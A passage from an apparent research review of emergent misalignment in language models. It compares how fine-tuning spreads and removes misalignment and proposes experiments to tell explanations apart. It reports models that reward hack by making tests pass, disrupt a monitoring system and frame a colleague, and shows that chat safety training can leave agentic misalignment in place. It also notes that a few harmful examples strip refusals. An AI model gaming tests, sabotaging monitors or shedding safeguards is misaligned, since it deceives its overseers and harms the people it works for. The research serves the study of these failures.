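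| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 conversations | The same request | Near zero | 0.41% |

The cues changed where misalignment appeared, but it was still broad. A model that had learned to poison fish dishes gave misaligned advice about making money when the question mentioned the maritime industry. With the Python cue, cutting insecure code from 90% to 20% of the training data lowered GPT-4o's rate of misalignment by only 2.7 points, and some misalignment remained at 5%.

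Later training on good data worked much better than mixing. The final rate of 0.41% is about ten misaligned answers out of 2,400 (eight questions, 100 answers each, three training runs). The original model gave none. The misaligned answers came mainly from two questions, which suggests that a little misalignment remained rather than a largely intact bad character. For comparison, the original study of GPT-4o found that evoking the coding context raised misalignment from 20% to 65% without any repair.

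Dubiński and colleagues also tested inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction to the training prompts to make the bad behavior seem expected. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code while telling it that it was a malicious, evil assistant. Earlier work had found that this reduces misalignment when the instruction is absent. But misalignment returned under system prompts that asked the model to be honest or truth-seeking. Those prompts had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code. The inoculated models' misalignment rate was as high as 31%, depending on the prompt.

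Another experiment mixed 90 training examples whose answers matched Adolf Hitler's biography with about 3,000 ordinary examples. Without inoculation, the models claimed to be Hitler in 31% of replies to prompts formatted like the 90 examples. Inoculation with an instruction about adopting an unexpected character almost eliminated this in nine of ten runs. However, repeating the instruction after training raised the rate to nearly 100%, and telling the models never to adopt an unexpected character also brought the claim back at substantial rates. The models had apparently learned to respond partly to the instruction's wording instead of its meaning. Results varied widely between runs, and a differently worded inoculation left a much narrower set of cues that triggered the claim.

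The source of the training answers affected how much misalignment remained. After GPT-4.1 was trained on deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, repeating the inoculation instruction produced misalignment in 21.6% of its replies if another model had written the answers, and in 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. In DeepSeek-V3.1, the corresponding rate fell from 18.4% to 3.1% when the training answers included written reasoning, though the two runs may have differed in other ways. The reasoning may help by explaining why the wrong answer was appropriate.

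### Reward hacking in production training

The most realistic evidence on reversing broad misalignment comes from reinforcement learning at Anthropic. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task as intended, for example by making a program's tests pass without solving the problem. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) that models that learned to reward hack on Anthropic's coding tasks also misbehaved in unrelated evaluations.

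Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute later reproduced the experiment with open models. According to *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), the Anthropic researchers introduced the possible hacks either by describing them in the prompt or by training the model on invented documents about them. They then had the model practice coding tasks on which the hacks worked. The tests for broader misconduct covered behaviors such as disrupting a monitoring system and framing a colleague.

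Anthropic's researchers then gave the misaligned models safety training with human feedback on chat-like prompts. Dubiński and colleagues report that this removed misalignment on chat-like tests, but that up to 70% of the original misalignment remained on agentic tests, where a model acts through tools instead of only answering questions. A developer who tested only conversation would have thought the training had removed all the misalignment.

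Inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in the same study, and Anthropic began using it to train its Claude models. The tests did not repeat the inoculation instruction, so they don't show how much misalignment it could have brought back. Training on finished transcripts with the instruction added worked less well, especially on agentic tests.

Golechha and colleagues obtained reward hacking fairly consistently, but not broad misalignment. They trained Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS models with roughly 7 to 120 billion parameters. In one run, a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model framed a colleague in 65% of trials but gave misaligned answers to only 2.5% of the standard questions. Its average misalignment rate over six tests was 12.8%, nearly all from the framing test. A control model with no opportunity to hack also became slightly more misaligned. In two of the four models, reading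 documents about reward hacking increased misalignment even before reinforcement learning, an effect the Anthropic study had not found.

The reproduction also included inoculation prompting, but Golechha and colleagues later agreed in a comment exchange that low misalignment rates and wide error bars made those results hard to interpret. The reproduction supports the finding that reward hacking can spread to other misconduct, but suggests that this depends heavily on the model and training setup.

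### How a broad change can get a shallow repair

The earlier toy model of gradient overlap shows how a repair can fix a model's behavior in conversation but leave misconduct in coding tasks. The model scores bad behavior as a + b on coding prompts and a + c on advice prompts, where *a* is the weight they share, *b* is specific to coding and *c* is specific to advice. After training on bad code, a = 0.5, b = 0.5 and c = 0.

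Suppose a developer then trains the model on good advice until the advice score returns to zero. Gradient descent lowers *a* and *c* equally, so the weights become a = 0.25, b = 0.5 and c = −0.25. The advice score is 0, but the coding score is still 0.75. Good advice on more subjects would lower *a* further without changing *b*, so the coding score could never fall below 0.5. Training on good code instead would return *a*, *b* and both scores to zero.

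This matches the difference Wang and colleagues found between repairing a model with secure code and with health advice. It may also explain why mixing left so much conditional misalignment. With eight harmless topics mixed into the bad code, the coding score stayed at 1, but training on those topics afterward would lower it to about 0.56.

Dubiński and colleagues propose a similar division between general and context-specific changes. A modest fall in a toy score can cause a much larger fall in the share of bad replies, which may be why their 10,000 conversations removed nearly all the misalignment that the coding cue could elicit. The same division would explain how reward hacking in Anthropic's models could affect many kinds of behavior while chat-based safety training repaired mainly chat. But neither study measured the two kinds of change inside the model, so the explanation remains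 a hypothesis.

### Removing good behavior and removing bad behavior

Emergent misalignment seems about as easy to remove as refusals, judging only by the number of examples needed. The results in the table come from different studies, so the rates in the last column are not directly comparable.

| Behavior removed | Training that produced it | Training that removed it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
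| Refusals in Llama-2-7B-Chat (Qi and colleagues) | Developer's safety training | 100 harmful examples | Harmful compliance rose from 1.5% to 88.9% |
| Harmful compliance (Guo and colleagues) | 100 harmless examples | 10 safety examples | Harmful compliance fell to 0% |
| Emergent misalignment in GPT-4o (Wang and colleagues) | 6,000 examples of insecure code | 120 to 200 harmless examples | Misalignment fell to 0.1–0.5% |

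These numbers do not show whether bad behavior is more or less durable than good behavior. The studies used different models and learning rates, and a single example can be as short as a sentence or as long as a large program. A model can also pass the tests for refusals while still failing those for emergent misalignment, or vice versa.

A well-trained assistant has also been trained on far more examples of good conduct than the few thousand bad examples in these experiments. If Ji and colleagues are right about elasticity, the effect of a small misaligned dataset should be easy to reverse for the same reason that safety training is, because each uses little data compared with the training before it. This would fit the return to good behavior in Askin and colleagues' models, although those experiments did not vary the amount of earlier training.

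Refusals seem unusually fragile compared with other things a model has learned. Guo and colleagues gave the same 100 harmless examples to models that had learned to answer science questions or had learned the content of news articles. Both abilities declined, but much less than harmful compliance rose in the safety-trained models. This supports a difference between refusals and learned knowledge, but the experiment did not test how refusals compare with learned misalignment.

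In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) came closer to a direct comparison by removing and restoring safety in the same models. They tested both changes on 1,900 harmful requests, with three language models voting on whether each reply was unsafe. As few as 13 harmful examples substantially weakened the safeguards of three of the four models. They then put Llama-3.1-8B through five rounds of alternating harmful and safety training. Both kinds of training became less effective over the rounds, and the model's general ability declined modestly.

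Their main comparison used different data in each direction. The harmful examples contrasted a specific unsafe answer with a standard refusal, while the safety examples contained more varied replies, some only somewhat safer than the alternatives. The researchers also ran the cycle with the same dataset in both directions, a fairer comparison, and report that the scores seemed to level off. All these tests concern harmful requests, so they cannot show whether malice toward users is easier to remove than refusals.

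Rao and colleagues' length-matched cycles are the closest comparison for emergent misalignment, because the good and bad answers address the same questions and the test stays the same. But they did not measure the loss of refusals in a comparable way. They also tried a benchmark of harmful requests and found no strong sign of misalignment on it. None of these studies removes both refusals and emergent misalignment from the same model with matched data and training, then runs both kinds of test after each step.

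## Experiments that can tell the accounts apart

Experiments that change one thing at a time in a single model could tell the accounts apart better than comparisons across studies can. The table lists each account's predictions for seven such experiments. These predictions follow from the simplest version of each account, and supporters of an account might not accept all of them.

| Test | Lost safety training (erosion) | Shared directions | Pretrained characters | Gradient spillover |
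|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence by token position | Model moves toward the base model, mostly in the opening | Change throughout the reply | Change wherever character affects content | Change where the text resembles the training data |
| Starting replies with aligned words | Rest of the reply is aligned | Misalignment returns | Depends on what the words show about the speaker | Misalignment returns on prompts like the training data |
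| Narrow fine-tuning after deepened safety training | Much less misalignment | Little difference | Little difference | Little difference |
| Constraining only the opening tokens | Much less misalignment | Somewhat less | Somewhat less | Less, in proportion to the opening's share of the gradient |
| Steering refusal and misalignment separately | Removing refusal exposes malice | Effects cross only if the directions overlap | A change of character affects both | No clear prediction |
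| The same narrow fine-tuning at every training stage | Little effect on the base model | Effect once the directions exist | Effect already in the base model | Effect at every stage |
| Narrow good training against narrow bad training | Bad training lasts longer | Equal for equal shifts | Bad training spreads more | Equal for matched updates |

In all of these tests, researchers should compare models that have learned the narrow task equally well, because Zhang and colleagues found that misalignment usually rises as the training loss falls. They should also use test prompts that are equally open-ended. Li and colleagues found that open-ended prompts tend to lie closer to advice data in the model's internal representation, which could make an effect of open-endedness look like gradient spillover.

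### Divergence by token position

One test would repeat Qi and colleagues' measurement on an emergently misaligned model. Researchers would fine-tune one copy of an assistant on bad advice and another on good answers to the same questions, then compare both copies with the original assistant at each position in a reply.

Divergence that peaks in the opening of a reply would reveal little by itself, because other kinds of training produce the same pattern. *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) reports this pattern for a model trained with DPO on preference data. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) reports it for reinforcement learning on mathematics, with a slight rise again near the end of the reply. Most of the divergence may also be unrelated to misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein cite an analysis by Arnold and Lörch (2025) in which alignment made up only about 3% of the total change in behavior.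 Subtracting the divergence of the copy trained on good answers would remove much of the divergence that is unrelated to misalignment.

Erosion also predicts where the model should end up, which is a better test. At each position, researchers can compute

M = D(π_assistant ‖ π_base) − D(π_narrow ‖ π_base),

where π_narrow is the model after narrow fine-tuning. M is positive if fine-tuning moved the model closer to the base model. Suppose that the base model gives a hostile word a probability of 0.3 and the assistant gives it 0.02. If narrow fine-tuning raises the probability to 0.3, M is about 0.28. If it raises the probability to 0.8, M is about −0.26, because the model has gone well past the base model. A return to pretrained behavior cannot explain that overshoot.

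The comparison also depends on which text the models are given. After a hostile opening, the original and misaligned models may predict similar next words, whatever caused the opening. Replies written by the original assistant avoid this problem because the misaligned model's predictions can diverge from them at every position. Nobody appears to have published this measurement for emergently misaligned models.

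### Starting replies with aligned words

Supplying the first few words of a base model's answer can make it refuse. Researchers could test whether the same method makes a misaligned model behave well by giving it the first 5, 10, 25 or 50 tokens of an aligned answer to an open-ended question, letting it continue, and judging only the part it wrote.

If misalignment depends mainly on the opening, starting the reply with a few aligned tokens should remove most of it. If fine-tuning shifted the activations at every token, misalignment should return later in the reply. The character account predicts that the effect depends on what the opening words show about the speaker. "Here are some ideas" suits a malicious speaker as well as a careful one, while a warning about somebody's safety suits a careful speaker much better, so the warning should reduce misalignment more.

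Models tend to continue a text consistently, so if misalignment returned after 50 clearly well-meaning tokens, that would be strong evidence against an explanation based on the opening alone. Good behavior after such an opening would be harder to interpret. It could come from this tendency, but it could also mean that fine-tuning eroded alignment only in the opening, or that the well-meaning tokens led the model to select a better character.

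A model might also notice that the supplied words are not its own and react to that rather than to their content. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) examines whether models can tell inserted text from text they wrote. Most replies from emergently misaligned models are aligned, so a convenient control is to cut off these replies after a set number of tokens and have the same model finish them many times. Nobody seems to have published results of the test on emergently misaligned models.

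### A two-by-two test of depth and data

If broad misalignment results from shallow safety training, deeper safety training should prevent it. Qi and colleagues' safety-recovery training, which teaches a model to return to a refusal partway through harmful text, could be used to test this. The staged method in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* is less suitable because it strengthened suppression throughout the reply, which changed the amount of safety training as well as its depth. Sun and colleagues' method might work for testing reasoning models. It is unclear whether anyone has applied narrow fine-tuning to models trained in any of these ways.

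A full design could run as follows:

1. Make two copies of an assistant that is known to become misaligned after training on bad advice, such as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Train both on the same 256 harmful requests with refusals, mixed with the same harmless conversations. In the "deep" copy, half of the refusals follow up to 100 tokens of a harmful reply. In the "shallow" copy, every refusal starts at the first word.
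2. Check that the training worked. Both copies should refuse plain harmful requests equally often. Only the deep copy should recover after a 40-token harmful opening and show a high KL divergence from the base model at later positions.
3. Fine-tune each copy on bad medical advice and, in a separate run, on good answers to the same questions. The good and bad answers should have the same average length. Repeat all four runs with several random seeds.
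4. Ask open questions unrelated to medicine, and exclude any misaligned reply that consists of medical advice. Also measure harmful compliance, the quality of medical advice, and misalignment on prompts that mention medicine in passing.

If m is the misalignment rate on the open questions, the design measures whether depth changes the effect of bad advice:

interaction = (m_deep,bad − m_deep,good) − (m_shallow,bad − m_shallow,good).

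The rates below are invented.

| Possible outcome | Shallow, bad data | Shallow, good data | Deep, bad data | Deep, good data | Interaction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth makes no difference | 20% | 1% | 20% | 1% | 0 |
| Depth protects against bad data | 20% | 1% | 3% | 1% | −17 |
| Depth protects against all fine-tuning | 20% | 8% | 13% | 1% | 0 |
| Depth makes misalignment worse | 20% | 1% | 35% | 1% | +15 |
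| No misalignment appears | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0 |

**If depth makes no difference** to broad misalignment, that would be good evidence that shallow safety training does not cause it, but would not help choose among the other three accounts. If the deep copy also kept its refusals after training on bad advice, that would show that fine-tuning can cause broad misalignment without removing refusals.

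**Depth protects against bad data.** The erosion account predicts this result most directly, but the other accounts can also explain it. Recovery training might strengthen a character who corrects mistakes, or move the activations so far toward good behavior that the same shift from the bad data no longer produces bad replies. It might also make the model learn the bad advice less well, which researchers can check by measuring the quality of its medical advice. Another control would train a third copy to recover from wrong arithmetic. If that protected the model equally well, the cause would be a general habit of self-correction rather than deeper safety training. The deep copy might also start malicious replies and then apologize, so researchers should judge the openings as well as the whole replies.

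**Depth protects against all fine-tuning.** In this outcome, even good medical answers cause some misalignment in the shallow copy, but not in the deep one. Bad advice adds 12 points in both copies. Erosion would explain part of the misalignment, but not the 12 points. The interaction is zero, as it is when depth makes no difference, so we need the separate misalignment rates to tell the two outcomes apart.

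**Deeper safety training may make misalignment worse.** Schreiber and Goldstein found that better-aligned models lost more of their alignment. Deeper training might tie more of a model's behavior to one direction, so shifting activations along that direction would affect more replies. The harmful text in the recovery examples could also be responsible, even though the training raises only the probability of refusals.

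**If no misalignment appears** even though the models learned the bad advice, the result would be evidence about that model and dataset but not about depth. If the models did not learn the advice, the test would have failed.

### Constraining the opening tokens

Researchers could fine-tune an assistant on bad advice while constraining the first five tokens of each reply, using the constrained loss that protected refusals in Llama-2. In a control run, they would instead constrain five tokens from the middle of each reply. They would then measure refusals and misalignment in both runs.

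The most informative outcome would be a model that keeps its refusals but becomes as misaligned as it would without the constraint on its opening words. Changes to those words would then explain the loss of refusals but not emergent misalignment. If the constraint prevented both and the control did not, the result would support the erosion account. It would still partly fit the character account, since opening words can set the tone for everything after them.

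Whether anyone has run this test is unclear. The closest experiment selects tokens by how much they contribute to learning. Masud and Parvez (2026), in *TAME*, started from a model that others had made misaligned with bad medical advice. For every token yᵢ in the training replies, they computed

s(i) = log p_misaligned(yᵢ) − log p_original(yᵢ),

with each probability depending on the prompt and the preceding tokens. A high score means that the fine-tuning had made the token much more likely. They then trained smaller models on the same text but ignored the loss on the 40% of tokens with the highest scores. A control run ignored a random 40%.

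| Training | Misalignment, Llama-3.2-1B | Misalignment, Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 8.6% | 4.5% |
| Random 40% ignored | 8.0% | 6.4% |
| Highest-scoring 40% ignored | 0.4% | 0.1% |

Some tokens evidently matter far more than others. But high-scoring tokens also tend to be improbable, and improbable tokens produce large updates, so ignoring them removed more of the training signal than ignoring random tokens did. After training that ignored high-scoring tokens, the Llama model's perplexity (a measure of how poorly it predicts text) was 12.5 on unseen bad advice, compared with 6.3 after full training. It had learned less of the bad advice overall, although it predicted the medical terms almost as well as the control did. A fairer control would ignore random tokens with the same total loss. Masud and Parvez ran each condition once and describe the study as preliminary.

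In the Llama data, the important tokens were often expressions of certainty, such as "completely", "perfectly" and "safe", and medical terms were underrepresented among them. This fits the idea that a model learns what sort of speaker gives the advice, but controlling for word rarity mostly removed the pattern in Qwen.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of position. The replies average about 60 tokens, so the first five tokens make up roughly 8% of the text. Masud and Parvez ignored five times as many tokens, regardless of their position in the reply.

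### Training-time defenses as evidence

*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of preventing misalignment while a model learns from bad data. Each defense interferes with training differently, so whether it works gives some evidence about the mechanism. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 5,400 examples from each of four datasets. Each table cell gives the misalignment rate on general questions, then the rate on held-out questions from the training subject.

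| Defense | Code | Legal | Medical | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0% / 51.6% | 25.3% / 22.7% | 19.8% / 51.7% | 26.3% / 16.8% |
| KL penalty at all positions | 0.4% / 25.7% | 2.2% / 8.7% | 1.6% / 35.8% | 2.0% / 6.6% |
| Penalty on changes in activations | 3.6% / 53.0% | 26.8% / 22.0% | 20.2% / 51.3% | 24.4% / 17.7% |
| "Evil" direction added during training | 0.1% / 51.3% | 1.0% / 3.9% | 0.2% / 29.7% | 1.8% / 6.2% |
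| Inoculation prompt | 1.9% / 53.2% | 16.5% / 18.1% | 9.8% / 52.5% | 17.9% / 14.7% |
| 5% random harmless examples | 0.6% / 51.7% | 2.3% / 21.2% | 4.4% / 52.0% | 1.4% / 17.2% |
| 5% selected harmless examples | 0.3% / 52.8% | 0.8% / 21.7% | 1.5% / 52.4% | 1.3% / 18.2% |

Each figure comes from a single run. A 32-billion-parameter model showed a similar pattern, though inoculation worked better in it.

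The KL penalty keeps the model's next-token probabilities close to the original assistant's. It cut general misalignment by about 90%, but it also reduced the narrow misbehavior and stopped the model from learning arithmetic with redefined symbols. Every account predicts less misalignment when a model changes less, so this result does little to separate them. Kaczér and colleagues also cite Soligo and colleagues' finding that misalignment spreads after brief further training without the penalty. This suggests that the penalty can keep a model at a narrow solution that it would soon leave under ordinary training.

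Penalizing changes in activations had almost no effect, but the penalty was probably too weak to test the shared-directions account, since the model learned the bad behavior just as well as before. The result would count against that account if the penalty had kept the activations in place.

Adding an "evil" direction gave more useful evidence. Suppose the bad replies require a malice score of 5 and the assistant starts at 0. If researchers add 5 during training, the model already gives the bad replies high probability, so training puts little pressure on the weights to raise the score. When the researchers stop adding the direction, the score returns to about 0.

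The code results fit this closely. General misalignment fell to the original model's level, while the model still wrote insecure code as often as before, so it could apparently learn the narrow task without the general shift. For legal advice, however, the defense also removed most of the narrow misbehavior, so the direction seems to have affected both narrow and general behavior. The experiment does not distinguish the shared-direction account from the character account, because Kaczér and colleagues derived the direction by comparing replies under "evil" and "helpful" system prompts. Repeating the defense with an equally strong random direction would show whether the protection was specific to malice.

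Adding the direction also kept reinforcement learning from improving a smaller model's accuracy on school mathematics. Accuracy normally rose from 66.3% to 90.7%, but with the direction added it ended at 66.0%, or at 38.3% with a higher strength.

A small number of harmless examples removed most of the general misalignment without affecting the narrow misbehavior. The shared-directions account predicts this when training gives the model a reason to learn a gate, and the gradient account predicts it too. Kaczér and colleagues chose replies that misaligned models predicted much worse than the aligned model did. They excluded refusals because training on them made the models less coherent. The defense worked without them, which weakens any explanation of broad misalignment as a loss of refusals alone. But the harmless examples may have confined the misalignment to certain cues, as they did in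 Dubiński and colleagues' experiments.

For code, the models used to select the harmless examples were trained only on legal, medical and security data. This suggests that misalignment from code and misalignment from advice share some structure. The evidence is weak, though, because random examples had already lowered the rate to 0.6%.

*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) gives more direct evidence about characters. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on unpopular tastes and mixed in examples in which the model describes itself. These self-descriptions prevented misalignment better than general harmless examples or an inoculation prompt. If statements about the assistant are unusually effective, the model may be learning about a speaker as well as about kinds of reply. An important control would use equally long statements about a different assistant.

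### Steering refusal and misalignment in the same model

A cross-test would compute a refusal direction and a misalignment direction in one model, change each separately, and measure both behaviors after each change. If adding the misalignment direction caused malice but left refusals intact, and removing the refusal direction stopped refusals without causing malice, the two behaviors would have separate controls. Joad and colleagues found that directions from different kinds of refusal share only part of their effect, so it would be worth testing both a direction computed from safety refusals and one computed from a mix of refusal types.

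In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) computed a "compliant" direction from prompts that told a model to be compliant or the opposite, and tested its effect on 313 harmful requests. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this direction had a cosine similarity of only −0.18 with the refusal direction, but adding it lowered refusals from 97.4% to 1.6%. The model actually complied with 42.2% of the requests and gave degenerate replies to the other 56.2%.

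Removing the compliant direction at layer 20 brought refusals back to 96.8%, while removing a random direction at layer 22 left them at 1.6%. Zhong and Li conclude that the persona controls whether refusal is expressed in the late layers. But they had also added the compliant direction at layer 20, so removing it there mostly cancels their intervention. Removing it at layer 18, before the addition, had no effect, as expected. Removing it at later layers is more informative. This restored refusals to 85.9% at layer 22 and 49.8% at layer 24, which suggests that later computation still depended partly on the added direction.

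Zhong and Li also tried adding the refusal direction back. Adding it before the compliant direction left refusals at 2.6%, while adding it afterward, at layers 22 and 24, raised them to 65.5%. This is better evidence that a change in persona can block refusal late in the computation. It does not show that a malicious persona has the same effect. Zhong and Li also computed an "evil" direction, but their refusal tests used only the compliant one, which is likely to reduce refusals simply because it is a direction for compliance.

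Orgad and colleagues' pruning experiments are the closest weight-level test. To make a direct comparison with refusal, researchers could disable the refusal weights before narrow fine-tuning and check whether the model becomes more misaligned, or less, than it does with those weights intact.

### The same fine-tuning at every stage

The OLMo-3 checkpoints that Orgad and colleagues used for pruning could also help test whether narrow fine-tuning causes misalignment even before safety training. Researchers would fine-tune two copies of each checkpoint, from the base model to the final assistant, one on bad advice and one on good advice, with the same data at every stage. They would then prompt every copy with unfinished sentences and compare the gap in misalignment between the two copies across checkpoints.

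If the gap were as large in the base model as in the final assistant, that would rule out erosion of safety training as the main cause. If the gap appeared only after safety training, the result would be ambiguous, because a stable assistant character might first appear at the same stage. Researchers could separate these possibilities by training two branches from one checkpoint with equal amounts of assistant training, including safety examples in only one. A gap in both branches would be evidence against erosion.

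No one appears to have published the full series from base model to final assistant, but some studies cover parts of it. Schreiber and Goldstein compared some base models with their finished assistants and got mixed results. Wang and colleagues found broad misalignment in models without most safety training. Tice and colleagues changed the pretraining data, but all four of their models still became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three narrow datasets.

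### Narrow good training against narrow bad training

The last test is whether good behavior learned on one subject spreads as widely, and lasts as long, as bad behavior does. An ordinary assistant is a poor starting point because good training has almost nothing to improve. Kaczér and colleagues' model gave misaligned answers only 0.08% of the time before any fine-tuning. A better starting point would be a model that misbehaves about half the time. In the toy model with a malice score, shifting the score by 3 would raise that rate to 95% or lower it to 5%.

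Researchers could train one copy of a safety-trained model on good answers and another on bad answers to the same questions, with both sets of answers matched for length and token probability. They would measure how far each change spread to other questions, then give each copy the opposite training and count the steps it took to return to its original rate of bad answers. They would repeat the experiment with a model that has had little safety training. If the effects of training on good answers lasted longer than those of training on bad answers only in the safety-trained model, its earlier safety training would probably be the reason.

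The shared-directions account predicts that shifts of equal size toward good or bad behavior will have roughly equal effects, while the character account allows the effects to differ. In the invented Bayesian example, one bad reply multiplies the odds of malice by 50 and one good reply halves them, so it would take nearly six good replies to cancel one bad one.

Wang and colleagues needed far fewer examples to realign GPT-4o than to make it misaligned, which suggests the opposite. Fine-tuning clearly does not add up evidence as strictly as the Bayesian example does. But GPT-4o already had extensive safety training, so the result does not show that good training is inherently more durable.

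Training on good answers can also cause misalignment. Zhang and colleagues trained models on human answers to chemistry questions, using either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answer to each. Both sets caused broad misalignment, though the downvoted answers caused more. This is consistent with fine-tuning eroding alignment somewhat in general, and bad content adding to the effect. In Kaczér and colleagues' experiments, however, misalignment after training on good answers was between 0% and 1.3%, so the size of any general effect seems to depend on the data.

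A model's replies alone may not show how much of a change remains. When Wang and colleagues repaired an insecure-code model by fine-tuning it on correct health advice, the toxic-persona feature became less active but did not return to its original level. A matched test should therefore track internal activations after each reversal and check whether the old behavior comes back faster the second time. No published study appears to have compared good and bad narrow training under these conditions.
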